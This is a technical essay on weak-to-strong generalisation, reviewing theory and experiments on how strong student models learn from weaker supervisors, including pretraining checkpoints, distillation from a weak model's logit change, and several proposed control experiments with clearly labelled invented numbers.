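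The theorem shows that both directions are present in the student's weights after a single training step, but it does not give the student's test error. Moniri and Hassani note that much longer training on the supervisor's outputs could make the student forget the hard direction.

Awano and Suzuki's model comes closest to the usual meaning of elicitation. Pretraining narrows the student's search for the right direction from the full d-dimensional input space to an s-dimensional subspace, but does not identify the direction itself. The student then generates training inputs, almost all from this subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The number of training steps the student needs grows as s^(3/2) and does not depend on d, apart from logarithmic factors.

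With 10,000 input directions and a subspace of 100, this is on the order of 1,000 steps. Training the supervisor could take on the order of 10 billion examples if the simplest component of the target function has degree four, even if the supervisor also knows the subspace. These figures leave out constants, so they are only useful for comparison.

In this theory, the student does not surpass its supervisor on the target feature, and the supervisor's own error limits how accurately the student is guaranteed to find that feature's direction. The student's advantage is that it keeps features for other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had. Awano and Suzuki also proved that ordinary fine-tuning on the target task's true scores, with inputs from all directions, can destroy features that resemble the target. The theorem explains how a weak supervisor can efficiently bring out one ability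 without damaging others. It does not explain how a student can outscore its supervisor on the supervisor's own task, which PGR measures.

### A test with equal ceilings and different overlap

The theories predict that a student inherits more errors when it shares more of the features behind them. Comparing existing students cannot test this cleanly, because models with different features usually have different ceilings too. The following design is a proposal, with invented numbers. It avoids altering the strong model by adding features to a linear probe:

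1. Keep the 500 leading principal components of the strong model's activations. Train the supervisor as a probe on 100 components of a small model.
2. Build student A from the 500 strong components plus 50 of the supervisor's 100. Build student B from the same 500 plus 50 components of another small model from a different family.
3. Train both students on true labels, and change which components B receives until the two ceilings are within half a point of each other. Use a separate validation set for this.
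4. Measure the overlap. For each of the supervisor's components, calculate how much of its variation a linear function of the student's features can predict on fresh examples, then take the average.
5. Train both students on the same weak labels, using many more labels than features, and compare their retention and correction rates.

Multiplying the average in step 4 by 100 gives the equivalent of the overlap o in the variance formula, without a random rotation. The added components should have the same scale in both students, because larger features are easier to learn.

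Suppose the overlap is 80% for A and 50% for B, and both have a ceiling of 82%. If A corrects 12% of the supervisor's errors and B corrects 25% at a similar retention rate, the additional shared features probably carried errors over to A. If the two correct errors at the same rate, sharing these features made no difference, and the gain must depend on something the two students have in common, such as the strong model's representation of the task.

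A third student that receives all 100 of the supervisor's components provides a check. It can reproduce its supervisor exactly, so its gain should disappear with squared-error training, no penalty and enough labels. If the gain remains, training has not run long enough for the comparison between A and B to be reliable.

The experimenter should run the test with one supervisor trained on 500 true labels and another trained on 20,000. If A inherits more errors than B only when the supervisor had 500 labels, overlap mainly causes the student to inherit errors that come from limited data, as *Discrepancies are Virtue* describes. If the difference remains with 20,000 labels, the student also inherits errors caused by the supervisor's features, which more true labels would not remove.

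### Separating new features from reweighted old ones

Full fine-tuning requires another control, because the student may either create new features or make existing ones more prominent. This proposal extends the 72/78/82 experiment:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the strong model on weak labels and keep the original.
2. Run both models on a large set of unlabelled examples. Record the activations of every layer of the original and the last layer of the copy.
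3. Fit a linear function that predicts the copy's activations from the original's.
4. On new examples, use this function to calculate the part of the copy's activations that the original explains.
5. Train probes with the same true labels on the original activations, on the explained part alone, and on the copy's full activations.

The explained part is a linear function of the original activations, so it contains nothing that a probe on the original could not find with unlimited labels. If a probe on this part does better, the reason must be that fine-tuning made old features easier to find with limited labels. Any further improvement from the copy's full activations comes from features that are not linear functions of the old ones. Two invented outcomes illustrate the difference:

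| Features given to the probe | Mostly reweighted | Mostly new |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 72% | 72% |
| Explained part of the copy | 77% | 73% |
| Full activations of the copy | 78% | 78% |

The number of activations is a practical obstacle, because a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations has 131,072, which may exceed the number of examples. The experimenter can keep only the leading principal components of each layer, but a small component that fine-tuning later amplifies would then look like a new feature. To see how much the method misses, they can replace the copy with a randomly rotated version of the original's last layer. This version contains only old features, so the linear function should explain nearly all of it.

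A feature can also be new in this sense without containing new knowledge, because the original model may have held the same information in a form that no linear function can extract. Training a small nonlinear classifier on the original activations would reveal some of these cases. If it also reaches 78%, the information was already there. If it does not, fine-tuning may have taught the model something, or the classifier may have had too few labels to find information that was already there. Repeating the comparison on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining would show whether the improvement depends on what the model had learned by then.

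## Changing the amount and kind of pretraining

Pretraining is the most expensive thing to change, because one new run can cost far more than all the fine-tuning in the earlier tests. But some developers publish checkpoints from many stages of pretraining, so an experimenter can compare students that differ only in how much text they were trained on. These comparisons help test the claim that weak labels teach the student nothing new and only select a concept it has already learned.

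### How selecting a concept would work

Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that can write complicated code. Such a model should also be able to tell whether code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only have to indicate that this is the task.

Selection needs few labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student holds the right concept and K others that have nothing to do with the task. The supervisor is right 70% of the time, so the right concept agrees with 70% of the weak labels, while each of the others agrees with about half. If the student adopts the concept that agrees with the most of n labels, a standard bound limits the chance of a wrong choice:

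chance of a wrong choice ≤ K × e^(−0.02n)

About 580 labels keep this below 1% when K is 1,000, and about 920 are enough when K is a million. The supervisor's errors increase the number of labels the student needs, but they do not limit its final accuracy, because the concept comes from pretraining rather than the labels.

This fails if one of the student's concepts is "what this supervisor would answer". That concept agrees with every label, so the student would select it and copy all the mistakes. The explanation therefore requires that the student has the right concept and either has no accurate model of the supervisor or has one that is much harder to find.

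### A theory with one hidden direction

Yao and colleagues worked out a mathematical version of this idea in their 2026 paper on pretraining. Each input is a list of d random numbers, with extra variance λ along one hidden direction, v. The true answer is a nonlinear function f of the input's position along another direction, v*. The supervisor and the student both use f, but each has its own direction. We can picture each model as an arrow of length 1, and the model is accurate if its arrow points nearly the same way as v*.

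The student learns in three steps:

1. Pretraining looks only at unlabelled inputs and finds the direction in which they vary most. With enough data and a large enough λ, this is close to v.
2. The result is a line, which could point either way. The student starts from whichever of the two arrows fits the weak labels better.
3. The student trains on the weak labels, using a fresh example at each step.

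The second step is selection in its simplest form, because the labels settle a single either/or choice.

If v is close to v*, the student starts near the truth. Yao and colleagues call a start near enough if the cosine of the angle between the student's arrow and v* is at least some value τ. Within this region, they proved that:

pull towards the truth ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance

Here μ describes how steeply the true loss curves around v*, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can shift the average gradient. The right side is positive while the distance is greater than φ/μ, so training brings the student closer until the supervisor's bias is as strong as the pull. This leads to a limit on the expected squared distance from the truth:

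squared distance ≤ k × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − k) × (step noise + 2φ²/μ²)

The factor k starts at 1 and shrinks during training. The term 2 − 2τ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and the step noise depends on the learning rate. The formula omits a term that vanishes as d grows.

As an invented example, suppose τ = 0.95, μ = 1, φ = 0.1 and the step noise is 0.01. The limit starts at 0.10, falls to 0.065 when k is one half, and cannot fall below 0.03. Of that 0.03, 0.02 comes from the supervisor's bias, which adding weak labels would not reduce.

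The theorem does not show that training on weak labels makes the student overtake its supervisor. A supervisor fits its own labels perfectly, so the pull at its position is zero. If the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality puts it within φ/μ = 0.1 of the truth. Its squared distance is then at most 0.01, which is better than the 0.03 guaranteed for the student. If the supervisor is outside the region, its squared distance is more than 0.10, but then the student was already closer to the truth before training.

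Some of the simulations do show a gain from the labels. In one, Yao and colleagues started the student further from the truth than its supervisor, but with a suitable learning rate it ended up closer to the truth than the supervisor was. In another, long training moved students back towards their supervisor's error, as in the results on early stopping.

The simulations also show why the kind of pretraining matters. When the hidden direction was almost unrelated to the task, students failed even when it stood out very clearly in the data. More pretraining of this kind would only have taught them an irrelevant pattern more thoroughly.

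### What the "hard concept" assumption does

The theory assumes that the true answer is a hard concept, meaning that f has no overall linear or quadratic trend. Formally, its first and second derivatives both average to zero. The standard example is f(z) = z³ − 3z, where z follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Its slope, 3z² − 3, averages to zero because the negative values near z = 0 cancel the positive values farther out.

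A random vector in 10,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with v*. Training could build on this slight alignment if f had a linear trend, but without one, the random error in each step overwhelms it. Yao and colleagues adapted a theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues (2025) to show that, in that case, a randomly initialised student learns almost nothing, even from true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

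The claim that learning fails without pretraining therefore depends on the concept being hard. The claim that a good start helps rests on the proof that the student is pulled towards the truth, which assumes only that f has bounded derivatives and is not flat on average. So for an easier concept, pretraining could still help without being necessary.

The simulations are a weak test of the hard case. Extra variance along v also increases the variance of z unless v and v* are orthogonal. With λ = 15 and a cosine of 0.5 between v and v*, the variance of z is 4.75 and the average slope of z³ − 3z is 11.25 instead of zero, so the simulated concept has a clear linear trend. Yao and colleagues also simulated the function 2 tanh³(z), which never decreases and so has a positive average slope. They estimated from that simulation that the helpful region extends about 50 degrees from the true direction.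 Their proof guarantees only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the function.

### What hundreds of checkpoints showed

In their experiment with real models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The tasks came from HH-RLHF, where the model predicts which answer people found more helpful, and CAI-Harmless, where it predicts which answer is less harmful. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 for weak supervision and 4,000 for testing. They froze each checkpoint, trained a linear output layer for one pass over the weak labels, and repeated this with five random seeds.

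All four combinations of model family and dataset showed the same pattern: the earliest checkpoints made poor students, later ones outperformed the supervisor, and accuracy eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation. With Pythia, the first 15 checkpoints produced essentially no gain. These cover less than 3% of Pythia's pretraining, because its developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start.

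The researchers also trained linear probes on true labels at each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they measured how well probe accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss each predicted the student's accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Student and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
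| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases. But the probe and the student are nearly identical, since both are linear classifiers on the last layer of the same frozen checkpoint, one trained on true labels and the other on weak ones. The probe's accuracy is therefore nearly the same measurement as the strong ceiling, and the correlation mainly shows that students do better when their ceiling is higher. Any two quantities that rise early in pretraining will also correlate over that period. A stricter test would be whether small fluctuations in probe accuracy on the plateau predict fluctuations in the student's performance.

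The experiment also differs from the theory in how pretraining could help. In the theory, pretraining supplies a starting point and the student then changes direction, whereas the experiment fixes the features and trains only the linear output. Fitting a linear output with cross-entropy has no poor local minima, so with enough training the starting point makes no difference. Pretraining must therefore have helped by improving the features. It may also have made training faster, since one pass through 4,000 examples in batches of 16 is only 250 updates, and a linear output can learn more from each update when the checkpoint's activations are larger. Training every linear output until its loss stops falling would remove this possible effect.

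### Whether the gain appears abruptly

Yao and colleagues describe the pattern as a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change at a critical value, and the change becomes sharper as the system grows. Their theory contains one, because pretraining cannot detect the hidden direction until λ exceeds a threshold. The checkpoint results are less clear evidence of one, because a smooth curve that starts below a fixed line and ends above it must also cross it at some point.

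A steady rise in the ceiling model's score could produce the whole pattern. In the invented example below, the supervisor always scores 62%, and the student's advantage over guessing is always 90% of the ceiling model's.

| Ceiling | Student | Student minus supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54.5% | −7.5 points | Not meaningful |
| 60% | 59.0% | −3.0 points | Not meaningful |
| 63% | 61.7% | −0.3 points | −30% |
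| 66% | 64.4% | +2.4 points | 60% |
| 70% | 68.0% | +6.0 points | 75% |

The gain seems to emerge, and PGR jumps from −30% to 60%, even though the way the student learns from weak labels hasn't changed. The published checkpoint curves cannot rule out this explanation, because they compare students with the supervisor's fixed score and don't show the ceiling at each checkpoint.

The tested OLMo checkpoints are also unevenly spaced. The researchers tested each of the first 100 but only every fifth one after that, so a plot by checkpoint number stretches the early part of training. To show a real transition, an experimenter would have to plot the correction rate against the amount of pretraining text and find a jump without a matching jump in the ceiling. The jump should also become sharper in larger models. Without that evidence, "gradual emergence" is a safer description.

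### Gains without pretraining

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalisation. Taken literally, this conflicts with proofs that it occurs in random-feature students and other models that start without prior knowledge.

They argue in an appendix that these proofs show a gain is statistically possible when the student has a suitable architecture or the right regularisation. Their own claim is about large language models, where tasks are complex and training from a random start often fails. They add that several other theories also depend on pretraining, and that some of the papers acknowledge this. For example, the misfit theorem requires a student that can represent the true function with fixed features, which in practice come from pretraining.

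The reply resolves the conflict by narrowing the claim. Few people would dispute that a language model needs pretraining to judge which of two answers is more helpful. A model without pretraining fails at this even with true labels, so its failure with weak labels reveals little about weak supervision. Pretraining makes the student strong, but we still have to explain why a strong student doesn't simply copy its supervisor's mistakes. The argument about the misfit theorem has a similar weakness, because the theorem applies to any suitable features, including random ones.

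The comparison was also uneven, since a single pretrained supervisor taught students from every stage of pretraining, including some with almost none. In random-feature theories, neither model is pretrained. One proposal for a fairer test is to pair each student with a supervisor from the same stage. If a student from an early stage beats its supervisor, the gain doesn't require much pretraining, even if both models are poor at the task.

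### Whether the pretraining data contained the task

Pretraining could also help simply by showing the student the task, or something close to it, before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. They thought it very likely that their models' pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ. People wrote that data, so the student had already seen human-level answers. Human text would contain no examples of abilities beyond any person's, so those abilities might be harder to bring out in a future model.

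The chess results show that pretraining on related data does not guarantee a gain from weak supervision. The pretraining data included records of games between players rated 1,800 or higher, in the same notation as the puzzles. These records contain the moves people played, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. Even so, the models performed well on the puzzles before fine-tuning. Some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than this baseline, so training on the weak labels had damaged an ability they already had.

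The image experiment with AlexNet comes closer to ruling out leakage. The students were probes on DINO models, which had learned from images without class labels, so they can't have been recalling answers from pretraining. Trained on AlexNet's labels, the students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, while AlexNet itself scored 56.6%. A prompt could not have brought out this ability either, because DINO models do not take written instructions.

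This shows that a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the task's labels, but it doesn't show that AlexNet's labels merely selected concepts the student already had. The probes learned from 40,000 pictures in 1,000 classes, or about 40 per class, and AlexNet labelled about 23 of those 40 correctly on average. If its errors were spread over many other classes, the correct label would often still be the most common one among similar pictures. Much of the gain could then have come from averaging the labels of pictures that looked similar in the features learned during pretraining.

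### What prompting shows

Prompts provide better evidence of selection because they contain little information about the task. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven tasks, which covered science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and moral judgements.

Prompts with correctly labelled examples worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest, where five examples often did about as well as fine-tuning on the whole dataset. Weakly labelled examples gave worse results, though a stronger supervisor helped. For the largest students, prompts with weakly labelled examples matched plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better.

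Five yes/no labels can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, far too few to teach a model science or ethics. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, all five labels will be correct only about 17% of the time. The model's ability in these subjects must therefore have come from pretraining.

However, the selection may not have come from the labels either, because the prompts also described the task in words, for example telling the model to answer 1 if the answer to a science question was correct and 0 otherwise. An experimenter could measure the labels' contribution by replacing them with random ones and keeping the description. Leakage may also favour prompting over fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues suspected this, since a prompt should work best when it resembles text the model has already seen, but they did not test it.

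### Adding task text without labels

A more direct approach is to pretrain the student further on relevant text and see whether it then gains more from the same weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this in the reward-modelling experiment where the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations. That text included all the candidate answers, even those that people had ranked lowest, but no preference labels.

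They expected this to make the relevant concept more prominent. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on product reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without being given sentiment labels. The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and PGR reached about 30 to 40% when they also used true labels to choose the best point to stop training. PGR also rose when both the supervisor and the student had the extra step.

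This is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers deliberately changed the student's unlabelled training and gave the ceiling model the same extra step. It does not show which part of the text helped. People or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have learned from better text than it could have produced. Burns and colleagues suggested using only answers from weaker models. Another control, proposed here, would be to train the student on the same amount of text from unrelated conversations. If PGR rises just as much, the student needed practice with the format rather than the concept.

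### Comparing checkpoints with equal ceilings

The following design is a proposal. It asks whether pretraining does anything for weak supervision beyond raising the ceiling:

1. At every checkpoint, fit a linear output to plenty of true labels and measure the ceiling.
2. Choose pairs of checkpoints whose ceilings are within half a point of each other, but where one has seen at least four times as much text. The plateau late in pretraining is a good place to look.
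3. Measure the ceilings again on new questions, since some pairs will have matched by luck.
4. Train both checkpoints on 125, 250, 500 and more weak labels from the same supervisor, up to 4,000. Then do the same with true labels.
5. Compare accuracy, retention and correction rates at each number of labels.

If pretraining matters only through the ceiling, the students from the earlier and later checkpoints should perform alike. If more pretraining makes the concept easier to select, the later checkpoint should need fewer labels. Suppose the later checkpoint leads by four points with 250 weak labels. If it also leads by four points with 250 true labels, it simply learns faster, but if that lead is only one point, most of its advantage comes from coping better with the supervisor's errors.

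### Removing the concept from the pretraining data

Removing a concept from the pretraining data is a stronger intervention than reducing the amount of pretraining, and it has been tried with images. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) pretrained a classifier on small versions of the pictures in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It then fine-tuned the classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, after replacing between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Averaged over this range, the test error was 28.7% for networks trained from scratch and 15.9% for pretrained ones. The error was 14.5% when the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 were removed before pretraining.

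General visual features were therefore enough for the pretrained network to resist wrong labels, and it did not need to have seen the relevant classes. This counts against the strict version of the selection claim. But the errors were random, and random errors are easier to resist than a weak model's. The networks without pretraining also made 100 passes through the data, while the pretrained ones made ten, with a much lower learning rate. Hendrycks and colleagues saw short fine-tuning as a reason to expect a benefit from pretraining, because networks memorise wrong labels when they train for too long. Some of the improvement may therefore come from early stopping, which pretraining makes practical.

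A proposed version for language models would use chess, because a filter can recognise chess notation fairly reliably. The experimenter would pretrain two models of about a billion parameters on the same corpus, after removing all the chess for one model and an equal amount of randomly chosen text for the other. A smaller model that has seen chess would supervise both. The table shows invented scores on chess puzzles.

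| Student's pretraining | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess included | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| No chess, if labels only select | 40% | 39% | 58% |
| No chess, if labels can teach | 40% | 49% | 58% |

The result is informative only if the model pretrained without chess can still reach high accuracy when trained on true labels, and it may need a great many of them. If this ceiling falls to 42%, the experiment shows only that the model is bad at chess. Filters also miss some chess data, and a model can learn about boards, pieces and planning from text about other games.

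### Inventing a task after pretraining

Inventing a task avoids the need to filter the pretraining data or pretrain a new model. The experimenter would make up a rule after the model's pretraining has ended, so no earlier text can contain it. For example, a fictional animal might be "velnic" if it has a striped tail or webbed feet, but not both. Each test item would describe an animal in ordinary prose, and the student would decide whether it is velnic. Before training on the task, the student should score about 50%, which is easy to check.

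The experimenter then makes two copies of the strong model and continues their pretraining:

- Copy A reads thousands of short stories that mention which animals are velnic, always in line with the rule but never as questions and answers.
- Copy B reads the same stories, but with the word "velnic" assigned to animals at random.

A small model supervises both copies. It should be trained on so few true labels that it makes systematic mistakes, such as calling every animal with webbed feet velnic. The experimenter also trains both copies on true labels, adding more until their ceilings match.

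If copy A corrects many of these mistakes and copy B reproduces them, knowing the concept beforehand caused the correction. If both correct them equally well, the gain does not depend on knowing the concept beforehand, so it must come from the student's general features or the limits of its training. Copy B may also have learned from its stories that the word means nothing, which would put it at a disadvantage. Comparing it with a third copy that reads no stories would show whether this has happened.

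## Testing whether the student learns a direction of improvement

In nearly all tests so far, the student learns from one supervisor's answers, usually on classification tasks. Researchers have proposed the direction account for reasoning and other written answers. In this account, the student learns instead from the difference between a weak model and an even weaker version of it, so the student's performance need not fall to the weak model's level.

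### Adding the weak model's change to the student

The methods extend on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, a teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns from its own text, including its mistakes.

In July 2026, Yu and colleagues replaced the teacher with a combination of three frozen models: a copy of the student from before training, a weak model and a weaker version of that model. Each produces logits, which are scores for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z₀, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the student's copy, the weak model and the weaker version, the student's target is:

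target = softmax(z₀ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The number α sets how strongly the change counts. At every token of its own text, the student minimises KL(student, target). In terms of probabilities:

target ∝ student's original probability × (weak model's probability / weaker version's probability)^α

Suppose only two next tokens are plausible, one of which leads to the right answer, and that the weaker version gives this token a probability of 20%, the weak model 40% and the student 60%. The odds of the right token rise from 1:4 in the weaker version to 2:3 in the weak model, a factor of 2.67. With α = 1, the student's odds rise by the same factor, from 3:2 to 4:1, so its target is 80%. Ordinary distillation from the weak model would set a target of 40%.

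The student's original logits also give training a stopping point. Without them, according to *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), a student that learns only from the change in logits ends up putting all its probability on the token whose logit rose most.

The idea also applies when the teacher is larger than the student. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) had already found that comparing such a teacher with its own earlier version improved distillation.

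### How much ordinary distillation achieves

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and a program called a verifier rewards correct answers. The student was Qwen3-8B. They used separate weak experts that another research team had already trained for mathematics and code. They also tested whether the student's mathematics training carried over to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

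| Model | Mathematics | Code | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before RL | 14.9 | 54.8 | – | – |
| Weak model after RL | 48.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student, weak model's change | 51.8 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 27.0 |

The weak expert is weak only in the sense that it is smaller than the student. In mathematics it scored nearly three times as high as the untrained student, so most of the student's improvement there is ordinary learning from a better model. The experiment also did not include an 8B model that learned directly from the verifier, so there is no ceiling and we cannot calculate a PGR.

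On GPQA-Diamond, ordinary distillation produced 15.5 of the 17.6 points that the student gained, and took it 2.6 points above the weak model. A student can therefore outperform its teacher even if no one isolates the teacher's change. The most likely reason is elicitation, meaning that the student learned a better way of working through problems and applied it to its own knowledge of science. Yu and colleagues' analysis of the text is consistent with this. Among the 1% of tokens that the change strengthened most, 15.7% belonged to planning steps, compared with 8.6% of all tokens. Using the change added the other 2.1 points, which is about four of the test's 198 questions.

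Ordinary distillation may nevertheless use the same direction. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) splits its training signal into two parts:

log(teacher / student) = log(teacher / teacher's earlier version) + log(teacher's earlier version / student)

The first part is the teacher's change, and the second pulls the student towards the weaker version from which the teacher started. In the two-token example, the change raises the log-odds of the right token by 0.98 and the pull lowers them by 1.79, so ordinary distillation makes the student worse. If the student had started with the same log-odds as the weaker version, the pull would have been zero and the two methods would have had the same target.

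This would explain why ordinary distillation did so well in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the student and the pre-RL weak model had similar mathematics scores. The two methods should differ most when the student starts well ahead. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. RL had raised their weak 1.5B model from 28.5% to 51.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and their 7B student started at 56.7%. Ordinary distillation lowered the student to about 50%. When they used the weak model's change as a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point, the student reached 63.1%.

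Even so, training on a weak teacher's outputs does not always limit the student to the teacher's level. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary distillation on all 25 teacher-student combinations of five Qwen2.5 sizes, from 0.5B to 14B. Whenever the teacher was smaller, the student's best score exceeded the teacher's. However, the teachers had been trained with RL and the students had not, and the best scores come from checkpoints picked on the test set. When a student's accuracy later fell, its agreement with the teacher kept rising, as in the early-stopping experiments. Using the teacher's change instead of its outputs produced a larger peak gain in 12 pairs, and its advantage was concentrated in pairs with a smaller teacher.

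### Using the change to rescale the student's gradient

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae et al., September 2026) describes a method that gives the weak model a smaller role. The student learns by RL from a verifier, and the weak model's change affects only the size of each step.

Let g be the verifier's gradient for the student's logits at one token, and let d be the weak model's logit change, centred and scaled to length 1. The method replaces g with:

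new gradient = g + λ(d · g)d

This multiplies the part of g along d by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.5, d = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4), the new gradient is (4.5, 4). If g is (−3, 4), it becomes (−4.5, 4), so the method also strengthens steps that go against the weak model's change. Park and colleagues phase in this second effect because the student's early attempts are less reliable.

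Once the phase-in ends, reversing the sign of d would not change the update, because d appears twice in the formula and the two minus signs cancel. The method can therefore succeed even if the weak model's change only identifies which tokens matter. Its success is weaker evidence that the student learns a direction of improvement than the success of Yu and colleagues' method, in which reversing the change would push the student the wrong way.

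Park and colleagues compared the methods with a 4B teacher and an 8B student on one mathematics test and two logic tasks. They averaged each score over five checkpoints, so the results depend on how fast the student learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2 |
| Weak model after RL | 44.0 |
| Verifier only | 45.4 |
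| Ordinary distillation | 45.7 |
| Change as a reward (Feng and colleagues) | 37.8 |
| Change added to the logits (Yu and colleagues) | 49.2 |
| Verifier's gradient, rescaled | 60.8 |

Here one form of the change did worse than ordinary distillation and another did better. Park and colleagues took the settings for both forms from the original papers, so retuning might change the ranking. The rescaling method came out well ahead, but only that method and the verifier-only baseline gave the student true feedback on its own answers.

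The weak model's change can also include changes that aren't improvements. On the Color Cube puzzle, RL had made the weak model's answers much shorter. The student's answers became shorter too, and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues measured the weak model's change starting from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening had happened, the student's accuracy reached 89.5%.

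### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Preference training gives the student a similar comparison in the form of whole answers. The student sees a chosen and a rejected answer to the same question, and training increases this margin, where π is the student's current probability and π₀ its original one:

margin = log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

In a preference pair, the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and both can be worse than what the student would write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed that training on such pairs can still improve a strong model, and reported successful training with weak chosen answers.

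Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, extended this to several pairs of weak models. They always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, without checking whether it was correct. All the weak models scored below the student, Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies a frozen model. They then rotated the adapters' main directions into alignment and averaged them. The table gives average scores for reasoning and for answering questions with a search tool.

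| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs in one training run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Simple average of the adapters | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Aligned average of the adapters | 79.3 | 58.0 |

In the most useful control, Sun and colleagues trained the student to imitate only Qwen3-4B's chosen search answers, and it did worse than before training. Training on the same model's answers paired with those of Qwen3-1.7B raised the score from 50.7 to 52.9. The student therefore gained something from the comparison with a worse answer that it did not gain from the better answer alone. They ran this control for only one pair of models.

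The labels were noisy. When exactly one of the two answers to a reasoning question was correct, it came from the larger model only about two thirds of the time. For most pairs, checking the final answers could not show which was better. Preferring the larger model's answers can still point towards improvement on average, as long as the errors do not share a pattern that the student learns.

Some pairs of models move the student in the wrong direction. With two models from the ZeroSearch family, the student's score on one search benchmark fell by 1.3 points, even though the larger model's answers were again the chosen ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models learned different things because they had trained in environments of different difficulty. An experimenter would need some true answers to detect such a pair before using it.

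### Where true feedback enters

The weak model's change can carry a verifier's feedback to the student even if the student never meets the verifier. Feng and colleagues show this for RL with a penalty of strength β on moving away from the starting model. If the weak model reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, then for every answer to a given question:

log(probability after RL / probability before RL) = reward / β − constant

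The change then ranks answers exactly as the reward does. Real training only approximates this, and the RL used to train Yu and colleagues' weak experts did not include the penalty. But in either case, the change comes from thousands of checked answers. A gain from it therefore shows that a small model can pass on true feedback with little compute, which is different from showing that a student can learn from weak supervision alone.

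Yu and colleagues also tried two pairs that involved no new RL. The student started at 17.0 in mathematics and 57.6 in code.

| Pair of weak models | True answers used | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before RL | In the weak expert's training | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B with a correct and a wrong hint | In the hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |
| 4B and 0.6B, as released | None in the experiment | 23.0 | 58.8 |

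The last row is the best evidence that a direction of improvement can come from weak models alone. The student gained six points in mathematics from two models that both scored below it. The gain was 4.7 points when the smaller model was 1.7B instead of 0.6B, as we would expect if a wider gap between the two models gives a clearer direction. The experiment did not include a student trained only on the 4B model's outputs, so we cannot tell how much the subtraction contributed. The developers of the released models may also have used true answers or stronger models to train them.

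*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a verifier to train the weak model, but never changes the student's weights. The two models take turns extending one line of reasoning, and the student gives the answer. In a small test with Qwen3-4B as the student, a weak model trained with ordinary RL lowered accuracy in mathematics from 96.9% to 89.8%. With a weak model that had learned to work with another model, accuracy was 96.1%. Improving the weak model's own answers therefore does not automatically help a stronger model that reads them.

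### A test with four training targets

The following design is a proposal. It gives the same student the same prompts and number of training steps, and changes only the target for each token:

| Arm | Target |
|---|---|
| Weak model's outputs | softmax(z⁺) |
| Weak model's change | softmax(z₀ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)) |
| Random change | softmax(z₀ + kr), where r is a shuffled version of the change |
| Student's own outputs | softmax((1 + c)z₀) |

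The last arm makes the student more confident in what it already prefers. With c = 0, the student would match its target from the start and learn nothing. This control matters because Yu and colleagues tested their models by sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A student could therefore score higher by choosing its most likely tokens more often, without learning a direction from another model.

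For the random arm, the experimenter should shuffle the change among the student's 32 likeliest tokens. A shuffle over the whole vocabulary would promote nonsense words, and the real change would outperform the random one too easily. The same preceding text should always produce the same shuffle, or the random changes would average out and leave the student nothing consistent to learn.

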